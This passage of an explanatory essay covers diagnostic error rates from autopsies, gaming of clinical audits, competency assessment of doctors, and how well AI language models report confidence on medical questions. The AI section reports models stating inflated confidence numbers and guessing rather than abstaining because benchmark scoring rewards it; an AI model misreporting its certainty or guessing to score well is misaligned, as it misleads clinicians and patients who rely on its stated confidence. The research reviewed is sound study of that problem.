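Across 53 sets of autopsies from a 40-year period, the median rate was 23.5% for major errors and 9.0% for class I errors. Both rates fell over time, class I errors by about a third every ten years. Newer studies still find many errors, though their definitions and patients differ. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings in intensive care unit* (2021) reported a discrepancy in 23.1% of autopsies and a class I error in 2.3%. *Clinicopathological discrepancies in the diagnoses of childhood causes of death* found a discrepancy in 39.5% of 881 infants and young children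 who died between 2016 and 2022.

Doctors often reply that these rates are misleading because they request autopsies mainly for puzzling cases. Shojania, Burton and colleagues tested this in *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates* by comparing three intensive care studies. A British study with an autopsy rate of 8% found important missed diagnoses in 39% of autopsies. A Belgian study with a rate of 93% still found them in 26%, and a French one fell in between. But selection may matter more than this comparison suggests. In one example from the researchers' statistical model, a hospital finds major errors in 26% of autopsies when it examines 14% of deaths, and still finds them in 10% when it examines every death.

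Shojania and colleagues also cite several studies in which doctors had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would reveal an important missed diagnosis. A hospital that performs autopsies only when its doctors feel unsure will therefore miss many of these errors. An audit of clinical AI that sampled only the system's low-confidence answers could have the same flaw.

Autopsies have become rare. In the United States, the share of deaths followed by an autopsy fell from 19.1% in 1972 to 7.4% in 2020, according to *Autopsies in the United States in 2020* (Hoyert, 2023). Among hospital inpatients, it was 3.1% in 2020. Most of the remaining autopsies follow accidents, killings and other deaths from external causes, from which a hospital learns little about its diagnoses. Until 1971, hospitals had to autopsy 20% to 25% of deaths to be accredited. Cost also plays a part, since an autopsy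 cost about $1,275 in a survey reported by PBS's *Hospital Autopsies On the Decline* (2012), and insurers do not pay for it directly. In Germany, the rate fell from almost 60% in the 1960s to about 10% in the early 2000s, according to *Discrepancies between clinical diagnosis and hospital autopsy* (2021).

With fewer autopsies, doctors hear about fewer of their mistakes, and diagnosis looks more accurate than it is. Shojania and colleagues illustrate this with a study of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Doctors had diagnosed 77 cases in living patients, and autopsies revealed another six, so doctors seemed to have caught 77 out of 83, or 93%. But only 14% of the hospital's dead had an autopsy. If the rest had contained missed cases at the same rate, the total missed would have been 6 / 0.14, or about 43. Doctors tend to choose suspicious cases for autopsy,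 however, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 16, so they had caught roughly 77 out of 93, or 83%.

A similar correction for tuberculosis in San Francisco lowers the share of cases that doctors detected from 96% to 83%. The plausible range is wide, from 42% to 91%, because too few of the dead had autopsies to estimate the number of missed cases precisely.

### Gaming and tunnel vision

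Some doctors ignore feedback, while others respond to the measure instead of the problem behind it. Ivers and Foy distinguish gaming, which is manipulating data to appear to meet a target, from tunnel vision, which is neglecting more important work that isn't measured. They cite a study by Catlow and colleagues in which feedback led endoscopists to game their targets. Gaming is probably more tempting when more depends on the figures, as in Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays general practices according to their results on set indicators.

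Audit figures can also improve when care does not, even if no one is dishonest. *Audit and feedback to change diagnostic image ordering practices* found that feedback probably makes doctors order slightly fewer scans, but found no clear evidence that the scans they still order are more appropriate. Suppose doctors order 100 scans, of which 70 are necessary. If they respond to feedback by cutting both necessary and unnecessary scans by a tenth, they avoid three unnecessary scans but miss seven necessary ones. An audit that only counts scans would record this as a success. The evidence on appropriateness is of very low quality, so this may not happen in practice, but few trials would have detected it if it did.

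Targets can harm particular groups of patients too. A programme that rewards doctors for prescribing fewer opioids could worsen the care of people with sickle cell disease, whose severe pain doctors already undertreat. Auditors can watch for this by also tracking a measure that would get worse if doctors cut prescriptions too far, such as untreated pain. Ivers and Foy report that feedback programmes rarely include such a measure.

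## Competency-based assessment, from 1975 to now

An audit measures care that patients have already received, but hospitals that train doctors have to decide in advance whether a trainee may see patients alone or operate without a senior surgeon in the room. Under competency-based assessment, they base that decision on observed performance. For most of the twentieth century, they relied mainly on time served. A resident who had completed the required years, passed a written examination and made a good impression could practise independently, even if her supervisors had seldom watched her examine anyone.

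### The structured clinical examination

In the traditional bedside examination, a pair of examiners questioned each student about a few patients. Some students could get easier cases and kinder examiners than others. The US National Board of Medical Examiners gave up its clinical oral examination after finding that examiners' marks hardly agreed (Newble, 2004, *Techniques for measuring clinical competence*).

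Ronald Harden and colleagues in Scotland published an alternative in 1975. Students moved around 16 stations on a hospital ward, spending five minutes at each. A student might take a history from an actor playing a breathless nurse, then answer questions about that history at the next station, with no chance to go back. At some stations an examiner watched and ticked off items on an agreed checklist, such as whether the student sat the patient forward to listen to the heart. Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, recalls coining the name and acronym in 1977, while working with Harden in Dundee. That June the university's surgeons used the OSCE for their final examination, testing over 100 students in a morning.

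In an early comparison, the scores of 33 students on the structured examination correlated 0.63 with their marks on a written test. For two groups who took the traditional examination, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.21. Many of the structured examination's stations used multiple-choice questions and so resembled the written test, which weakens this evidence for the new format. The format was more clearly useful for explaining failures. Of seven students who failed one sitting, three were weak in all areas, two misinterpreted their findings, one had poor examination technique, and one had trouble only with the heart and circulation.

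Some examiners hated it, and one complained to Gleeson of "intellectual boredom". Newble raises the more serious problem that checklists favour what is easy to define. A student can earn marks for asking ten listed questions while missing the worry that brought the patient in. Students who see the lists will also practise them. Trained examiners who give one overall rating can be as consistent as those who use checklists, so Newble prefers to use both methods.

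Examiners can also use overall ratings to set the pass mark. They rate each performance as a pass, a fail or borderline, and the average checklist score of the borderline students becomes the pass mark for that station. The standard is therefore based on performances the examiners watched, though it still depends on their judgement.

The OSCE spread worldwide. In Beijing, doctors must pass one to complete their residency, according to *Evaluation of the objective structured clinical examination*. But the United States permanently dropped the clinical skills part of its licensing examination, which had 12 encounters of 15 minutes each, after the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted it.

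### Case specificity

Research has found that the choice of cases causes much more error in assessment than inconsistent examiners, which the inventors of the OSCE had thought were the main source. A student who deals well with chest pain may deal badly with dizziness, because she has seen less of it or never understood it. Researchers call this case specificity. According to *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the correlation between people's scores on different cases rarely exceeds 0.1 to 0.3.

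Suppose the correlation is 0.2. Then about a fifth of the variation in scores on a single case comes from lasting differences between candidates, and four-fifths comes from which case they happened to get and other chance factors. Averaging over $n$ cases leaves the first part alone and divides the second by $n$. If $r$ is the reliability of one case, the reliability of the average is

$$R_n = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/n} = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

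With 16 cases, this gives

$$\frac{16 \times 0.2}{1 + 15 \times 0.2} = \frac{3.2}{4} = 0.8$$

which is the usual minimum for an examination that decides someone's career. At ten minutes a case, such an examination takes two hours and 40 minutes. If $r$ is only 0.1, it takes 36 cases and six hours. Newble says that an OSCE used alone needs about four to eight hours.

Few medical schools can afford that, so many add a written paper, which covers more cases in the same time. Newble's own school combined a 90-minute OSCE, which had a reliability of about 0.6, with a 90-minute written test, which had a reliability of 0.8. The combined result also had a reliability of 0.8, but the written test alone was already that reliable, so combining the two did not make the measurement of practical skills more reliable.

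Some specialist examinations still rely on very few cases. In Australia and New Zealand, candidates to become intensive care specialists examine two real patients, with a separate pair of examiners for each. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* (Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 592 of these encounters and found that candidates' scores on their two patients correlated at only 0.30. It also estimated how reliable the result would be with different numbers of cases and examiners.

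| Cases | Reliability, one examiner per case | Reliability, two examiners per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 (current number) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 11 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Each extra patient makes the scores considerably more reliable, while a second examiner makes almost no difference. Differences between cases accounted for 63% of the variation in scores, and differences in examiners' strictness accounted for 3.5%. However, the examiners discussed their marks before recording them, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Candidates also saw different patients, so the 63% includes differences in how difficult those patients were. An OSCE avoids this by giving every candidate the same stations.

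Not every examination shows this pattern. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* reports that in a Korean OSCE, cases accounted for at most about 2% of the variation, and most of it came from the items within each case. An examiner there could improve reliability by adding items to each case.

Case specificity also helps explain why overall self-ratings are so inaccurate, because a doctor who handles one difficult patient well learns little about how she will do with the next.

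### Competence under test and performance in practice

Even a long and reliable examination shows only what doctors do when they know someone is watching. Epstein and Hundert, in *Defining and Assessing Professional Competence*, use a scheme with four levels: knowing the facts, knowing how to apply them, applying them in a simulation, and applying them in real practice. An OSCE tests the third level rather than the fourth, which is the one patients depend on.

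*Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues, 1991) compared what doctors did in a test with what they did in ordinary practice. Actors visited Dutch general practitioners who had agreed to such visits but did not know when they would happen. The actors presented four problems: a tension headache, acute diarrhoea, a painful shoulder and a diabetes check. No doctor detected any of the actors. Five months later, 34 of the doctors came to the medical school and saw the same four problems, played by different actors. They knew it was a test, had no time pressure and were asked to do their best.

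In the test, the doctors carried out 49% more actions, such as asking questions, examining patients and giving advice, than in their own practices. They completed 72% of the actions that were essential under national guidelines, compared with 55% in their practices. They also carried out more than twice as many actions that were superfluous under the guidelines, so some of the apparent improvement probably came from trying to impress the examiners.

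The correlation between the doctors' total scores in the two settings was −0.04, so the doctors who did most in the test were no more likely than the others to do most in practice. Four cases are too few to judge a doctor's general ability, but case specificity can't easily explain this result, because a doctor who knew a lot about diarrhoea had that advantage in both settings. The small number of doctors is a bigger weakness, because with only 34 the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.3.

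Rethans and colleagues found a stronger correlation between test and practice, 0.45, when they divided the share of actions that were essential by the length of the consultation. They concluded that tests can predict practice if they allow for efficiency and time. However, consultation length alone correlated 0.49 between the two settings, and the share of essential actions alone correlated only 0.08. The combined measure may therefore show little more than that doctors who are quick in one setting are also quick in the other.

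The gap between the settings means that poor performance at work is weak evidence of missing knowledge. A doctor who omits an essential question because she has ten minutes per patient will not improve by taking a course on the subject. The gap may not reflect bad practice either, as the doctors explained that they would normally spread a diabetes check over several visits.

### Watching trainees at work

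One response was to move assessment into the workplace. In the mini-clinical evaluation exercise (mini-CEX), which the American Board of Internal Medicine developed in the 1990s, a supervisor watches a trainee with a real patient for about 15 minutes, rates what she did and gives her feedback straight away. A similar form covers practical procedures such as inserting a drip. Patients and supervisors vary from one encounter to the next, so these assessments lack the standardization that was supposed to make the OSCE reliable.

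Assessments of unstandardised encounters turned out to be reliable, provided there are enough of them. *Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) collected reliability figures for several methods. The reliability of an OSCE rose from 0.54 with one hour of testing to 0.82 with four, and that of the mini-CEX rose from 0.73 to 0.92. Each figure comes from a single study and the designs differed, so they don't show that the mini-CEX is better. They do support the paper's main argument, that sampling many cases and judges matters more than standardising each encounter.

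In the United States, each residency programme has a clinical competency committee that turns many short encounters into a decision. Twice a year, the committee places every resident on a set of Milestones, which describe how a skill develops over five levels, from beginner to aspirational. Specialties have between 13 and 41 Milestones, grouped under six general competencies such as patient care and professionalism (Bradley and Andolsek, 2016, *A pilot study of orthopaedic resident self-assessment using a milestones’ survey*). The first specialties began reporting to the national accrediting body in December 2013. Level 4 is a suggested target for graduation, but the accrediting body did not require it.

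Bradley and Andolsek asked orthopaedic residents to rate themselves on the Milestones. The 71 who completed the survey gave themselves higher ratings in each successive year of training, and the researchers concluded that residents could assess themselves successfully. The study had no faculty ratings for comparison, and residents would produce the same rising pattern if they rated themselves only by how long they had been training.

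*Differences between resident self-assessments and faculty- assessments on Anesthesiology Milestones* (Xu, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) compared residents' ratings of themselves with faculty ratings at a hospital in Beijing. It analysed 88 evaluations of 64 anaesthesia residents, each covering 23 skills. The residents rated themselves higher than faculty did, by an average of about a quarter of a point per skill, on a scale where two points separate one Milestone level from the next.

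Although the average difference was small, residents and faculty often disagreed widely about individuals. Faculty gave a typical resident a total of 114 points, and 95% of residents' own totals should fall between 56 points below the faculty's total and 68 points above it. Residents overrated their use of ultrasound most and slightly underrated their basic knowledge, perhaps because regular written exams kept showing them what they didn't know. Residents with only a bachelor's degree rated themselves almost a point too high per skill, while those with higher degrees were accurate on average.

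The committee is an imperfect standard too. Its members discussed each resident until they agreed, and Xu and colleagues admit that members may have had few chances to see some of the skills. Agreement was lowest on looking after one's own well-being, which supervisors can hardly observe. Earlier comparisons also had mixed results. One study of anaesthesia residents found that their Milestone self-ratings closely matched the faculty's ratings, while another study, using a different scale, found that residents rated themselves lower than the faculty did.

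### From direct supervision to independent practice

A committee that places a resident at level 3 for "patient care" still has to decide whether she can be left alone with a particular patient. In 2005 the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate proposed instead judging trainees on entrustable professional activities (EPAs), which are whole, defined clinical tasks that trainees may do with less supervision once observers judge them ready. The usual scale has five levels: the trainee watches, acts with a supervisor in the room, acts with a supervisor on call, acts alone, and supervises others.

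Caring for a patient with suspected appendicitis is one of 18 entrustable professional activities that the American Board of Surgery introduced for general surgery residents in 2023. A new resident first watches, then assesses patients, interprets their scans and removes the appendix while a senior surgeon stands at the table, ready to take over. After an operation, the senior surgeon records on a phone how much help the resident needed.

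Her ratings build up over months, ideally from several surgeons and across different kinds of patients, such as a thin teenager, a pregnant woman and someone whose appendix has burst. *Reliability test of a smartphone-based measurement tool* estimated that 10 to 17 rated operations per resident, depending on the year of training, would give a reliability of 0.8. The competency committee reviews the ratings and may decide that she can begin while the surgeon is elsewhere in the hospital. If that goes well, she goes on to do the task alone and later to supervise juniors. She may operate on an appendix alone and, on the same day, on a bowel cancer with a senior surgeon beside her.

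The riskiest step is from direct supervision to supervision on call, because the surgeon can no longer see a mistake coming. Help arrives only if the resident realises that she is in trouble and calls. In 2008 Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues reported that supervisors deciding how far to trust a trainee consider her knowledge and skill, but also whether she knows her limits, is conscientious and tells the truth.

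Entrustable professional activities (EPAs) still rely on residents' self-monitoring, but only after other people have judged whether it can be trusted. They can judge it properly only if they also review cases in which the resident didn't call for help, because a surgeon who hears only about the patients who worried the resident won't learn about those who should have. Some researchers now propose similar stages of supervision for clinical AI.

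### Whether assessors' ratings predict results for patients

If outside assessment is to replace self-assessment, it should predict something that matters to patients. In one of the largest tests of whether it does, *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (2007), Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors who took Canada's national OSCE between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, the two provinces' regulators had upheld 696 complaints against them.

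Doctors whose communication scores were two standard deviations lower had a 38% higher rate of upheld complaints (95% confidence interval 18% to 61%). A written test of clinical decisions also predicted complaints, and communication scores improved the prediction even after accounting for that test.

The examination assessed communication in only three or four of its 20 cases, and the reliability of that score was between 0.25 and 0.50. A measure this noisy probably understates the true relation between communication scores and complaints. But the score is also of little use for judging any one doctor. Doctors averaged about three upheld complaints per 100 a year, so even a 38% increase would raise that to only about four, and most doctors with low scores would go years without one. Canada discontinued this examination in 2021.

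For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to each submit one video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing who was operating. The researchers compared the ratings with a registry of 10,343 patients.

| | Bottom quarter for skill | Top quarter for skill |
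|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Repeat operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Average length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

The surgeons chose their own videos and presumably did not send their worst, yet the ratings still separated them remarkably well. However, each quarter contained only about five surgeons, and surgeons in different quarters may also have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their hospitals.

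The same ratings did not predict complications after a related operation, sleeve gastrectomy. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) found complication rates of 5.7% for the surgeons rated highest at gastric bypass and 5.5% for those rated lowest. Case specificity could explain this, but so could the operation itself, which is less demanding and leaves less room for skill to matter. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) gives the second explanation some support. Peers rated videos of sleeve gastrectomy itself, and their ratings did not predict overall complications either. Highly rated surgeons did have a lower rate of repeat operations, 0.24% against 0.92%.

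Skill with the instruments also seems to matter less for longer-term results. Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016) reported in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* that patients of the best-rated and worst-rated surgeons had lost almost the same amount of excess weight a year after gastric bypass. A hospital could reasonably use such videos to find surgeons who need coaching in one operation, but not to rank surgeons' overall ability.

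*Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 Michigan surgeons' ratings of their own videos with their peers' ratings, dividing each self-rating by the peer rating. After gastric bypass, the surgeons who overrated themselves most had leaks in 0.65% of patients, compared with 0.27% for those with the lowest ratios. The researchers took this as a sign of poor self-awareness. But even if all the surgeons had rated themselves the same, the less skilled would tend to have higher ratios because their peers would rate them lower, as with Kruger and Dunning's students. Lack of skill alone could therefore explain the leaks.

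### Reluctant supervisors

Observation protects patients only if observers are willing to report what they see. In 2005 Dudek, Marks and Regehr interviewed 21 supervisors at the University of Ottawa about why they passed trainees whose work they thought inadequate. The supervisors said they lacked written evidence, did not know what to write down, expected the trainee to appeal, and had nothing to offer a trainee who failed. Later studies found the same reluctance in other health professions. Supervisors may also pass trainees because they like them or fear a bad review in return.

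Frequent short observations address some of this by producing the written record that supervisors said they lacked. A committee makes the final decision, so no single supervisor has to end someone's career. Better scales may also help, such as one designed by surgeons in Ottawa in 2012, on which supervisors record what they had to do during the operation, from taking over completely to not being needed in the room. A surgeon may find it easier to record that she took over than to call a colleague "unsatisfactory". None of this helps if supervisors avoid filling in the forms or if the committee sees only the lenient ones.

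The forms are a common complaint. A supervisor with a full clinic may complete several at once, days later, and tick the same box on each. This is hard to avoid because case specificity means that a reliable judgement needs many observations, and each one takes time from patients or teaching. Programmes can reduce the burden by assessing fewer tasks, but then they know less about the rest of a trainee's work.

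Canada has tried the approach on the largest scale. In 2017 the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons began moving its specialties to a national programme, Competence by Design, starting with anaesthesia and ear, nose and throat surgery. Residents pass through four stages. In each stage they must collect observations of many EPAs, usually by asking a supervisor to complete an electronic form.

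Many residents found that they spent their time getting assessment forms filled in. The programme's designers had meant most observations to be low-stakes coaching, but residents knew that a committee would read them and often treated each one as a test. Because residents could choose when to ask for a rating, they had a reason to ask after an easy case or from a generous supervisor, and little reason to be watched doing the procedures they were worst at. Doctors who audit themselves may favour their best charts in the same way.

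Defenders reply that these are faults in how hospitals carried out the programme. The Royal College treats the recommended number of observations as guidance, so a committee can promote a resident who has fewer, and several specialties have revised their lists of EPAs. Those changes reduce the paperwork, but residents still largely choose which of their work gets observed. Hospitals could have supervisors pick the cases at random, as in a good audit, but the supervisors would have to find the time. There is still little evidence on whether doctors who trained under the programme give better care than those who trained before it.

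## How AI models report confidence and how far it can be trusted, from 2017 to now

Calibration and resolution are much easier to measure in language models than in doctors. A researcher can give a model thousands of questions with known answers in a day and record its confidence in each response, while supervisors struggle to watch each resident often enough to judge her.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues found that neural networks, the type of program behind most modern AI, could become worse calibrated even as they made fewer mistakes. But in 2022 Kadavath and colleagues reported that larger language models are well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format, according to *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026). Later studies of medical questions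 had mixed results, which depended on how researchers obtained the confidence and how developers had trained the model.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest sign of a model's confidence is the wording of its answer, such as "this is probably pneumonia". But researchers can't test whether the model uses "probably" correctly, because nobody has defined how often answers containing that word should be right. The same problem arises when doctors say they feel "somewhat confident".

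Users can ask a model to state its confidence as a number. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had each model answer a question, then gave it the question and its answer again and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This method works with any chatbot, and anyone can read the result. However, the model generates "90" the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that answers rated 90 are right 90% of the time.

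Researchers can also look at the probabilities a model uses to produce its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If a multiple-choice prompt asks for only the letter of the right option, the probability of that letter shows how strongly the model favours that option over the others. The method suits one-letter answers better than a written diagnosis, where the probabilities also depend on the choice of words. Some companies don't release the probabilities.

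Even with one-letter answers, small scoring choices matter. Mariya tested Jais, an Arabic-language model, on Arabic medical questions. The Latin letters A, B, C and so on received less than half of the model's probability, because Jais often answered with the Arabic letter instead. Counting the Arabic letters as well changed the predicted answer on 35% of the questions, although overall accuracy hardly changed.

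Another method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how often the answers agree. If 16 of 20 answers are pneumonia, the confidence is 80%. For free-text answers, a program must first group those that mean the same thing. Disagreement is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

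Agreement among a model's repeated answers is less reassuring, because the model can make the same mistake every time. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* used 20 answers per question to measure eight models' confidence on questions about medical images, and found all eight overconfident. One of the largest, Qwen3-VL-32B, had an average confidence of 95% but answered 65% of the questions correctly. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* also found overconfidence with this method, including in models such as OpenAI's o1 that reason at length before they answer.

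Finally, developers can train a separate estimator on answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. It can use information that the model's own confidence leaves out. The estimator in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* also uses a measure of whether the answer depends on the image. Developers can measure this by distorting the image and checking how the model's output changes. If a distorted X-ray produces the same answer, the model may have guessed from the question alone.

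Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-3-27B on 171 questions with images from the Spanish residency examination. The model answered 67.8% correctly with the correct image, 69.6% with no image and 67.3% with an image from a different question.

### Rescaling

If a model is consistently overconfident, developers can correct its numbers afterwards. They take questions with known answers, find the adjustment that best matches confidence to accuracy, and apply it to new questions. A common method for token probabilities is temperature scaling. The model gives each option $k$ a score $z_k$, and the adjusted probability is

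$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is a single number that the developer fits. Setting $T=1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher $T$ pulls them closer together.

Mariya found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, needed a temperature of about 8.7 on English medical questions. If the model gives one of four options a 99% probability and splits the rest equally, that temperature lowers the 99% to 39%. It lowers a raw probability of 99.9999% to 65%. The adjustment therefore also reveals a difference that a reader of the raw numbers would have missed, because both looked nearly certain.

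Across two models and two languages, temperature scaling removed between 82% and 93% of the expected calibration error (ECE), but the confidence scores did not always become useful. Jais answered only 31% of the Arabic questions correctly, compared with the 24% expected from guessing. After scaling, its ECE was 0.042, low enough to count as well calibrated by the usual standard. But almost all its confidence scores were close to 30%, so it resembled Judge A, the imaginary judge who always states 90% confidence. Its scores were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.58, where 0.5 is chance).

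Platt scaling is a similar correction that works on any confidence score, including a stated number. If $s$ is the original score, the new one is

$$s' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where the developer fits $a$ and $b$ to past answers. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* found that this reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions, averaged over the mid-sized models. None of the changes to the prompt that it tried came close, and larger models were not reliably better calibrated than smaller ones.

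Platt scaling doesn't change the order in which answers are ranked by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. If a model was more confident in a wrong diagnosis than in a right one, it still will be after scaling. Changing the order requires new information, which the separate estimator is meant to provide. The estimator that checked whether answers depended on the image raised AUROC by an average of 0.073 on open-ended questions and by less on yes-or-no questions.

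Researchers can also use a model's confidence to produce a list of possible answers. In conformal prediction, they use past questions to set a cut-off so that the list contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Mariya's lists met their target rates almost exactly. But on Arabic questions, Jais's lists contained 89% of the options on average. A random selection would need 90% of the options to include the right answer as often, so a doctor would learn almost nothing from Jais's lists.

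### How training produces overconfidence

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This training penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it was, so a model that assigns a 90% probability to things that happen 60% of the time can reduce its penalty by lowering that probability. Models are therefore often well calibrated after this stage. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage and less so after the second.

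In the second stage, developers reward good answers. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% chance of being right and option B 40%. If it picks each in proportion to those chances, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always picks A, it will be right 60% of the time. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the probability the model gives to A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

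The same kind of reward discourages models from answering "I don't know". When a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular language model tests gave no credit for abstaining. Developers compete on these tests, where a model that guesses will outrank an otherwise identical one that abstains when it is unsure.

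Right-or-wrong grading explains guessing better than it explains exaggerated confidence numbers, because it ignores the confidence a model states. Human preferences may help explain the exaggerated numbers. Developers often train models on ratings from people who compare answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical image models, concludes that training models to follow instructions and satisfy raters makes them more accurate but inflates their confidence.

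Researchers disagree about how far better training could fix this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must give false answers to some inputs. Kalai and colleagues object that a model can easily avoid false answers if it is allowed to decline to answer. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be nearly useless in a clinic, so the practical question is how many right answers a model must give up to avoid the wrong ones.

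"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) proposes telling a model how confident it should be before it answers, and scoring it against that target. If the target is $t$, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, and "I don't know" scores zero. A wrong answer therefore loses three points at a target of 75% and nine at 90%. At the 75% target, a guess with a 50% chance of being right loses one point on average.

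A penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining worthwhile only if it is large enough. The penalty in the Spanish residency examination is small, so answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested whether four models could gain by leaving out the questions they were least likely to get right. They never could, because even the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence were right 29% to 47% of the time. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists two newer tests, AA-Omniscience and FACTS, whose scoring takes abstention into account.

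Developers can also reward a model for stating an accurate number. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $f$, its expected penalty under the Brier score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2$$

which is smallest when $f=p$, so neither exaggeration nor false modesty pays. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes ConRad, a method that uses rewards to train models to state calibrated confidence in a radiology report or in each sentence of it. Its developers compared that confidence with three raters' scores, but on only 50 reports.

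### Stated numbers against token probabilities

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. The researchers asked each model for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter. The stated confidence was nearly always above 80 and usually a multiple of five, whether or not the answer was right.

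| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of stated number | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 57% | 0.51 | 0.71 |

These were the most and least accurate of the nine models. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better in all nine, and the same was true on questions from China, Taiwan, India and France.

The best cut-off for GPT-4o was a token probability that rounded to 100%. Answers above it were right 98% of the time, and answers below it 66%. But the researchers chose the cut-off using the same questions they tested it on, which makes it look better than it would on new ones. Such a high cut-off also shows that token probabilities can rank answers well without matching the actual chance that an answer is right. A doctor who saw "97%" beside an answer would probably not guess that it belonged to the group that was right only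 66% of the time.

This study's results support the conclusion that the confidence number a chatbot writes in its answer is often the worst measure of confidence available. *OmniMed-Jev* cites the study, among others, as evidence for a broader claim, that a model's confidence carries little information about whether it is right, even when it comes from token probabilities. That claim is too broad, since an AUROC of 0.87 is a lot of information.

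### Warnings and missing answers

Examination questions always include the right answer, but patients' records often lack information a doctor needs. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when something is missing. They gave 500 four-option questions from a collection of Indian medical entrance examinations to three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and two small open models (LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B). Each model gave an answer and its confidence in it.

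In the first experiment, every question appeared in four versions. The first had no warning. In the second, the model was told that some clinical details might be incomplete. In the third, it was told that the case might be ambiguous and asked to consider this. In the fourth, it was told that there might not be enough information for a fully certain diagnosis, and that it should answer cautiously if it was unsure.

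Without a warning, GPT-5 was well calibrated, with 82.8% accuracy and 80.9% average confidence. GPT-4o was overconfident, with 78.4% accuracy and 90.9% average confidence. Mistral answered half of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 99%. The strongest warning lowered GPT-5's confidence by about one percentage point and barely changed its accuracy.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues regard the steady confidence as a failure to take uncertainty into account, but GPT-5 arguably did the right thing. A calibrated model should lower its confidence only when it is more likely to be wrong, and the warnings didn't remove anything from the questions or make the models much less accurate. The warnings also had more effect on the overconfident models than the researchers suggest. With the strongest warning, the share of questions that GPT-4o got wrong with high confidence fell from 18%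 to 13%, and GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 25% to 16%.

The second experiment is a harder test. The researchers replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which appeared at a random position in the list. Any other choice was now wrong. In the table, a confident error is a wrong choice with a stated confidence above 80%.

| Model | Accuracy, intact questions | Confidence, intact questions | Abstained after removal | Confidence after removal | Confident errors after removal |
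|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

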